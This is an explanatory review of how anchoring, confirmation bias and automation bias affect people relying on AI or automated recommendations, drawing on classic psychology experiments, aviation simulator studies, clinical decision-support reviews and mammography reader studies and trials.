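# Anchoring and Confirmation Bias in Human Reliance on AI Recommendations

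## What anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias are, and how they are measured

Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias are tendencies in judgement that can lead people to accept wrong recommendations from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Psychologists first demonstrated anchoring and confirmation bias in experiments that did not involve computers. The idea of automation bias came later, from research on aviation. All three are relevant whenever a program suggests an answer to the person making a decision.

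Anchoring is giving a first number or answer more weight than its reliability deserves, so that the final judgement stays too close to it. For example, a teacher might mark essays in a program that displays an AI-generated mark beside each one. She would have given one essay 40 percent on her own, but the screen shows 60, so she starts from there, takes off a few points for a weak ending and settles on 55.

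Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or trusting information because it fits what one already believes. Suppose the teacher also expects good work from this pupil. The program's mark of 60 fits her expectation, so she trusts it and does not reread the muddled second page. If the program had given 30, she might have looked for its mistake. Automation bias means letting an automated system's output replace one's own checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The teacher shows this bias if she enters the 60 although the second page plainly answers a different question from the one she set.

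### Anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), *Judgment under Uncertainty*. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the quantity by moving up or down from the number. According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the two psychologists had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the African countries, and people who saw 65 gave a median of 45 percent. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

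Nobody could learn anything about the United Nations from the wheel, so any influence it had was an error. An AI's suggestion usually carries some information, so showing that moving towards it is a bias requires further argument.

People can also supply their own anchor, such as the partial result of a calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough for the first few multiplications, which give a larger result in the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

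Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Later psychologists turned this into a step-by-step model. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it is not, they move some distance and check again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Because a range of values around the truth will seem plausible, someone who starts outside that range stops near the edge closest to the anchor.

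If this model is right, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint set at about half or twice the true length. The anchoring was very strong, with estimates averaging about 1,570 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones. Participants with a two-minute limit finished in less than half the usual time, yet their anchoring was not significantly stronger. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

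This result calls for caution because, in the river study, the group with the time limit reported feeling hardly more rushed than the group without one. In two of the later studies, which used a visual scale and a choice between two options instead of typed numbers, the anchoring effect largely disappeared, so there was little for time pressure to strengthen. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present version of the "stop too soon" model, though they still expect some model of adjustment to turn out right. They regard its main rival as already falsified. That model holds that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it, and that people build their estimate from those facts.

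The evidence that anchoring occurs is much stronger than the evidence for why it occurs. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 effect sizes. Estimates from people given high anchors and people given low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after adjustment for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number and when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The finding on incentives does not fit easily with what Tversky and Kahneman found when they paid participants. The finding on random numbers suggests that their wheel of fortune was a fairly weak anchor, and that a number people have some reason to believe may influence them more.

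### Confirmation bias

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. Each student tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason said whether each set conformed. He asked the students to announce a rule only when they were highly confident of it.

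The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it conforms. So will 20, 22, 24 and every other set that the student's rule can produce, because they are all in increasing order. Only a set that breaks the student's rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can show that it is too narrow.

Six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers increased by two. The successful students had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and many of those sets conflicted with ideas they had been considering. The unsuccessful students had tried fewer than four on average, and most of those sets fitted their ideas. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, the announced rule contained the idea behind the student's first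 set of numbers. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted it in more than half of the cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called the students' habit a "positive test strategy", meaning that people test cases in which they expect to find the property they are looking for. They showed that whether this strategy works depends on how the person's hypothesis relates to the truth, so testing cases that go against one's beliefs is not always better. In Wason's task, the typical guess was too narrow and lay entirely inside the true rule, so positive tests could never reveal the error. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "numbers that go up by two" would have been too broad. A positive test such as 1, 3, 5 would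 then have revealed the error, while tests of sets that did not go up by two never could.

Klayman and Ha also asked which kind of test is more likely to reveal a mistake when nobody knows how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The answer depends on how rare the condition being tested for is. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 10 have a disease, and a doctor whose rule picks out 10 people as sick and is right about 6 of them. The rule has wrongly picked out 4 healthy people and missed 4 sick ones. If the doctor examines one of the 10 people the rule picked out (a positive test), the chance of finding an error is 4 in 10, or 40 percent. If the doctor examines one of the other 990 (a negative test), the chance is 4 in 990, or about 0.4 percent. In general, when a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really exist, and these make up a share p of the population, a positive test is (1 − p)/p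 times as likely to expose an error as a negative one. This ratio is 99 in the example and falls to 1 when p reaches one half.

Klayman and Ha argued that the strategy is often sound because most real questions concern rare things. It fails in settings like Wason's, where the guess is too narrow and every test comes back positive. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted Wason's task for conversations with a chatbot.

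Wason's students chose their own evidence and always received accurate feedback. The teacher with the marking program receives a mark whether or not she looks for it, and the mark may be wrong. She is more likely to go wrong in how she treats the mark than in how she searches for evidence. Klayman and Ha noted that researchers had used "confirmation bias" for both kinds of error, and also for the tendency to discredit or reinterpret information that counts against a belief. Studies of AI advice mostly examine how people treat advice once they have it, and Wason's result alone does not show that people treat advice badly.

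### Automation bias, and where the three overlap

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from a system. The teacher commits one when she enters a mark of 60 for an essay that answers the wrong question. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the marking program also highlights copied passages but highlights nothing in this essay. The teacher then reads past a paragraph she would otherwise have recognised from the textbook.

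The boundary between automation bias and anchoring is not sharp. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists who worked with an AI, describes automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible and trust them blindly instead of looking for further information. It treats anchoring on an AI's output as one facet of automation bias. This fits commission errors reasonably well but omission errors badly, because in an omission error the system shows no number or answer for a person to start from. Anchoring can also happen without blind trust. The teacher who moved from 60 to 55 weighed the essay herself but still ended 15 points above the mark she would have given alone.

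Confirmation bias can work in the opposite direction from anchoring. An anchor draws a person's judgement towards the AI's answer, whatever they thought beforehand. Confirmation bias favours their earlier view, so they are readier to accept an AI that agrees with them and to dismiss one that does not. "Automation bias" means that the person deferred to the AI when they should have checked, whatever the cause. A teacher who enters the program's mark of 60 may have anchored on it, or may have liked it because she expected a good essay. She may also have been on her thirtieth essay of the evening and stopped reading. Counting accepted errors does not distinguish these causes. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the conditions, such as when the advice appears or whether it matches what the person already believes.

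### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the teacher writes down 40 percent before she sees the program's mark, then sees 60 percent and settles on 50 percent, her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she kept her original mark, and 1 means she adopted the program's mark. A negative value means she moved away from the program's mark, and a value above 1 means she moved past it.

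To judge whether a weight of advice reflects a bias, one needs to know how accurate the advice and the person's own estimates were. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and other research in which people typically moved only about 30 percent of the way toward the advice. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessed cancer risk with an AI's help and had an average weight of about 0.54. They interpret that figure as a moderate anchoring effect, although it is very close to the weight they describe as generally rational.

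The formula also gives no value when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes can produce large weights. A teacher who starts at 58, sees 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 2 for a change of four points. Many researchers therefore reset values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people reacted. Another version keeps the result between 0 and 1 by dividing the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice, but it ignores direction. If the teacher starts at 40, sees 60 and drops to 30, the original formula gives −0.5, while the alternative gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, the same value as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

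Researchers can also estimate the weight from many judgements at once, using a regression that treats each final answer as a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice. The weights become hard to interpret when the person and the AI work from the same information, because their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

Decisions such as pass or fail have no distance to measure, so researchers count cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues with four outcomes, each of which depends on both the person's first decision and the advice.

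| First decision | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Other researchers define the terms more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect AI advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, regardless of what the person first thought. Under this definition, it counts as over-reliance when the person and the AI independently make the same mistake. But von Felten and colleagues point out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the two already agreed, because the person may have paid no attention to the advice. The four outcomes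 exclude cases of initial agreement, so they also leave out false confirmation, in which an AI that makes the same mistake as a person strengthens the person's wrong judgement.

Medical researchers often count negative consultations, cases in which a person changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. For a pass-or-fail decision this is the same event as over-reliance in the table, but the reported percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Say the teacher makes 100 pass-or-fail decisions, first alone and then with the program's advice. In 20 of them she is right at first and the program is wrong, and she gives way in 5. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all AI-assisted judgements, which would give 5 percent. Schemmer's scheme divides by only the 20 cases in which she could have made this mistake, which would give 25 percent. Both percentages describe the same behaviour,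 so a reader who compared them across two studies would see a difference where there is none.

Researchers also need to count the cases where the program's advice helped. Suppose that in 30 other cases the teacher was wrong at first and the program was right, and she changed her mind in 18 of them. She then gained 18 correct decisions and lost 5, so she was better off with the program even though she over-relied on it.

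### When there is no first estimate

The weight of advice and the four outcomes both require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. In the original example, no such record exists because the 60 was already on the screen when the teacher opened the essay. If she enters 55, nobody can tell whether she came down from 60 or would have given 55 anyway. The 40 she would have given on her own is only an assumption of the example.

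Experimenters get around this with a control group. They randomly assign teachers to mark the essay either without the program or with the 60 already showing. If the unaided teachers average 40 and the others average 52, the suggestion has moved the average by 12 of the 20 points between 40 and 60, a shift of 0.6. This result doesn't show which teachers were influenced. Alternatively, experimenters can show different suggestions to different groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel. Their two anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the gap between the estimates was about 36 percent of the gap between the anchors.

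Few experiments on appropriate reliance use a concurrent procedure, in which participants decide once with the advice in front of them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 4 used this procedure and 20 used a sequential one, in which participants decide in more than one step; some used both. This is partly because researchers need a first decision to sort results into Schemmer's four outcomes. As a result, much of the evidence comes from people who had already committed themselves to an answer before seeing the advice, unlike the teacher who sees the 60 first.

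An AI may influence even the estimates people record before seeing its advice on a case, because they have already seen its advice on earlier ones. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use a screening tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, answering before and after seeing the advice on each patient. After registering their plan, the researchers realised that repeated advice could also affect the answers people gave before seeing the advice on the next patient, so they added each case's position in the sequence to their analysis. Similarly, a teacher's first mark for a fortieth essay may partly reflect the AI's suggestions on the previous thirty-nine, and measuring that effect would require a comparison with teachers who never saw the program.

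## Simulated flights with a faulty automated aid

Research on automation bias began with concerns about cockpit automation. By the 1990s, computers in airliners were detecting faults and recommending actions as well as flying the plane. Psychologists working with NASA suspected that people with such help would stop checking their instruments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving only some people an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help.

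### Students with and without the aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates each "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They gave most of their attention to using a joystick to keep a symbol centred on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. If the student did nothing, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

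Half of the students had an aid that announced events on the screen and told them what to do. It did not announce six of the 100 events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka therefore describes it as 94 percent reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, or 88 percent reliable overall. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

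When the aid stayed silent, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41 percent. The unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as a response, so an omission error meant the student had not reacted at all. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases, a commission error rate of 65 percent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

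The published article's abstract states that the unaided participants "out-performed" the others. They did so on the events where the aid failed, but the full set of scores in the NASA report favors the aided participants.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
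| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The two middle rows were calculated by subtracting the reported errors from the totals.) The aid led its users to give about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. Each failure cancelled the benefit of about four correct messages. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping overall at roughly one failure in every five events. This is only a rough guide, because they might well have watched a worse aid more closely.

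The aided group missed so much even though they did not trust the aid blindly. On average they put its reliability at about 82 percent, well below the true figure of 94 percent for each kind of message. Their tracking on the joystick task was no better than the unaided group's, which suggests they were not missing things because they had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to that task. They also did not find the work any easier.

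A questionnaire after the flights offers a better clue. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Aviation Today reports a comparison with social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, with the computer as a group member. But the students answered after flying, so some may have been describing what they did rather than why they did it.

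The participants were students earning course credit, with a few minutes' practice on simple gauges and nothing at stake. They knew the gauges were perfect, so anyone who followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it was plainly making a mistake that one glance would have prevented. This makes the result convincing but also unusual, because outside the laboratory checking usually takes longer and the source used for checking can also be wrong. The experiment shows that people may fail to check even when checking is quick and conclusive, but it doesn't establish how much they should check when checking is slow and inconclusive.

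### Pilots who remembered a fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, recruited professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits and gave them flights containing the same two opportunities for error. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had programmed the warning system to report an engine fire that did not exist. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

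Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports a detail that explains this contradiction. Pilots justified the shutdown by saying they remembered several other indicators that confirmed the fire, but those indicators had never appeared. Mosier calls this a "phantom memory".

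So the pilots thought they were following their own rule that a message needed support from other instruments, because they believed they had found that support. Their mistake combined automation bias with confirmation bias. They got an idea from the warning system and then recalled evidence that fitted it, whereas Wason's students looked for evidence that fitted an idea of their own. In the marking example, the teacher would enter the program's 60 and later remember, sincerely but wrongly, that the second page had answered the question.

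It is not clear when the pilots came to believe in the false evidence. They may have glanced at the instruments during the flight and seen what they expected to see, or they may never have looked and filled in the gap afterwards when asked to explain themselves. Mosier favours something like the first explanation, and argues that experience can make the problem worse because experienced pilots have stronger expectations. An instruction to check the other indicators could help a pilot who never looked, but would do much less for one who looked and saw signs of a fire that weren't there. In both cases, a person's own report of having checked an automated system is poor evidence that they did.

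Pilots can still notice contradictions, despite the false memories. In a later study that Mosier describes, pilots who faced conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more often. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

How often pilots make these errors is harder to say. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists. This suggests that automation contributed to the decision. But Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, lists a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues as having a 55 percent omission rate and no commission errors. This result is hard to reconcile with a simulator study in which nearly everyone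 shut down a healthy engine.

### A second crew member and a sense of accountability

Airliners have two pilots, and a second person might catch what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They all did a shorter version of the gauge task with the aid. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons.

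Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no significant effect, and neither did telling participants in training that they must verify each one. Only an explanation of omission and commission errors helped. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

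A second person could still help, despite this result. The "co-pilots" had 75 multiplication problems to work through while they monitored, which left them little attention for the gauges. The experiment also divided its 96 crews among twelve combinations of crew size, training and prompt, with only eight crews in each, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which two-person crews of real pilots still made the errors, but that study included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

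In their 1998 simulator study, Mosier and colleagues also tested whether pilots check automation more when they have to answer for their decisions. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, but those who said they felt more responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern in students and commercial pilots.

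However, the pilots were not assigned to feel accountable, and that feeling may not have caused them to check the instruments, since a careful pilot may do both. Imposed accountability may still work in some forms, as Goddard counts two studies in which it made people more vigilant and reduced their errors.

### From cockpits to clinics

Doctors had meanwhile begun to use software that interpreted test results, suggested diagnoses and checked prescriptions. For a doctoral thesis, Goddard systematically reviewed studies of what happened when such software was wrong, and published the review with colleagues as a journal article in 2012. Two figures from this review are widely cited.

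Goddard calculated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, though later papers credit the number to other reviews, including one by Lyell and Coiera from 2017. The calculation pools four experiments that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who received none. With the advice, 231 of 427 decisions were wrong (54 percent), and without it 172 of 407 were (42 percent). After weighting the four studies, Goddard got a risk ratio of 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

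The increase is therefore about 12 percentage points, not 26, and the evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. Three of the four experiments involved reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and in the fourth, nurses looked for errors in children's drug infusion orders. The analysis also counts decisions rather than people. One study included 360 decisions by only 30 physicians, and since one physician's decisions tend to resemble each other, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval indicates.

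An average across all wrong decisions can also hide the most important ones. In one of the electrocardiogram studies, 17 of the 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw the same traces without the reading.

The other figure is the rate of negative consultations, 6 to 11 percent of cases. Goddard regards this as the clearest measure of automation bias because it leaves out clinicians who were wrong before they saw the advice. The four studies behind it found rates of 6, 7, 8 and 11 percent. None had a control group, so some of these clinicians might have changed their minds on a second look without any computer. At least one of the studies, the source of the 11 percent, let physicians search electronic information resources of their own choice, which is quite different from giving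 them an automated recommendation.

As with the teacher's pass-or-fail decisions, the error rate depends on the denominator. In the study with the 7 percent rate, clinicians answered 29 percent of questions correctly before they used the system and 50 percent afterwards. If 7 percent of all answers went from right to wrong, clinicians lost about a quarter of their originally correct answers but corrected wrong answers amounting to about 28 percent of the total. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, similarly found that wrong alerts led to both omission and commission errors, while correct alerts brought a large benefit.

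Some studies in Goddard's review found no automation bias, even though the software made errors that could have led to it. In one, the software's false alarms looked different from the mistakes human observers tend to make, so people easily dismissed them. This suggests that a system's errors are more dangerous when they seem plausible to the user, and that counting errors is not enough to judge the risk. Few of the studies reported how many errors the software made.

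Alberdi (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" because it presupposes a cause. Someone who misses a problem when an alerting system fails to flag it may not have trusted the system too much, because several mechanisms can produce the same omission. If so, training people to trust the system less will fix only some of the errors.

The electrocardiogram studies give this objection some support. Skitka's students could look at a gauge that was never wrong, and without the aid they made almost no mistakes on the events where the aid failed. A doctor can check a computer's reading only by interpreting the trace, and clinicians without computer advice were wrong in 42 percent of the decisions Goddard pooled. Following the computer may be a reasonable policy for a doctor who knows she often misreads these traces, even though she will sometimes repeat its mistakes.

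## Mammograms read with wrong AI suggestions

A doctor can't check a computer's reading of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, any more quickly than its reading of an electrocardiogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists some deliberately wrong readings to find out how often the radiologists would follow them and whether experience would make them less likely to do so.

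### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI

The radiologists had to rate each mammogram on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means nothing looks abnormal, 2 means a finding is benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 very likely cancer. Category 0 means the woman needs other examinations first. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis. The step from 3 to 4 matters most. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, a Chinese study, counted categories 1 to 3 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant.

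Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. The screen appeared to analyse each image and showed the result with a heatmap. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the average experience of each group of radiologists.

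| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even so, the most experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average according to RSNA, misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists misjudged about four in five, but this does not mean they missed four in five cancers. Only the exact category counted as correct, so choosing 3 when the answer was 2 counted as an error.

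Suggestions that were too high biased the inexperienced readers most. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias for these cases, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, following such a suggestion would usually lead to unnecessary tests rather than a missed cancer. The inexperienced readers also gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own ratings a median of 2. Their low confidence in their own readings gave them a reason to defer to the AI.

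The biggest weakness of the experiment is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have got half of the categories right on their own, right suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have got 70 percent right, only about 10 points were added and about 50 were taken away. Each radiologist also saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the gap would have appeared without any AI.

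A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70 percent on the 40 test mammograms. If the averages in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced readers scored about 62 percent, the moderately experienced 64 and the very experienced 71. The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they rejected some right ones and caught few of the wrong ones. Their problem was more that they could not tell when to rely on the AI than that they relied on it too much overall.

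*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists three further reasons not to apply the figures to ordinary screening: the AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and the readings affected no patients. The effect could be smaller in practice, because radiologists may take less care when nothing is at stake. It could also be larger, because frequent errors should make readers more suspicious, so they might follow a rare error more readily. A separate study from Milan found a smaller effect, with readers following deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

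### A real AI that missed cancers

In *Automation bias in action*, a later British experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same mammograms with and without a real AI. As AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes, the readers first worked alone. Six weeks later they read with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. Of the 60 cases, 40 had cancer and 20 did not. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the mammograms without cancer.

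On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. The readers made omission errors, as Skitka's students did when the aid gave no alert, but they were experienced professionals who had usually spotted the same cancers six weeks earlier.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms with wrong marks, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 percent with the AI. On one of these images, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it displayed three marks. The AI gave these marks low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 percent, which may have reassured the readers.

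Because the AI round always came second, part of this pattern could reflect a general shift towards recalling fewer women. Such a shift would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the AI had no influence. The sample was also small, and the AI had missed 35 percent of the cancers because the researchers had included many of its errors in the test set.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the missed cancers with the AI than without it. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second rather than 0.47, and fixations lasted 0.54 seconds rather than 0.56. These changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless. If so, telling them to look more carefully might not have helped much.

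RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which the AI had the opposite effect on attention. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With a real AI's support, they were more accurate overall and spent more time on regions that contained lesions. An AI can draw attention to the lesions it finds and away from those it misses, so its overall effect depends on how often each happens.

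### Why screening trials can still show a benefit

The largest completed trial of this kind is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

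The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of the last one). If radiologists overlooked cancers because the AI had scored them low, many of those would later be diagnosed as interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

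Sánchez also reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that the number of readings fell by 44 percent. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so not all of the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 would otherwise have surfaced soon. Some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, but MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

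These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and Taib because the reader experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial measures the total effect across all women, most of whom the AI scores sensibly. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which the same AI version gave its top score to 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45 percent of the interval cancers.

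If 10,000 women were screened without AI, at the rates in MASAI's control group, radiologists would find 50 cancers, and about 18 more would surface before the next round. The AI would not give its top score to 5 or 6 of the 50. If readers using the AI overlooked these as often as Taib's readers did, they would miss 2 or 3 cancers that they would have found without it. But the AI would give its top score to about 8 of the 18 that they would have missed, and recognising 3 of those 8 would roughly make up the loss. A programme can therefore improve on average while automation bias delays diagnosis for some women.

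MASAI's procedure also gave radiologists less opportunity to anchor on a finished answer. Dratsch's screen displayed a BI-RADS category, the same judgement the radiologist had to make. MASAI's readers could see the overall risk score from the start, but they read each image before the AI displayed any marks, which it did only for scores of 8 and above. Two radiologists could discuss a difficult case at a consensus meeting before anyone recalled the woman. Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, and nobody with two years or less could read alone. Most of Dratsch's readers had far less experience.

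The readers in MASAI did not simply follow the AI's high scores. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would score 10. That would be about 4,000 of the first 39,996 women screened with AI, yet radiologists recalled only 861 women in all. They were not told to recall every woman with a score of 10, since most of these women have no cancer, but they were told to recall those in the riskiest 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

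Sánchez proposes that a mark on an image is safer than a conclusion because the clinician can easily check it by looking at the marked spot. No trial has tested this idea directly, but *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists, offers some support. When trainees changed a category after seeing the AI's output, one of several reasons was that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. This suggests that a mark can prompt clinicians to look again, while a conclusion alone may only reassure them.

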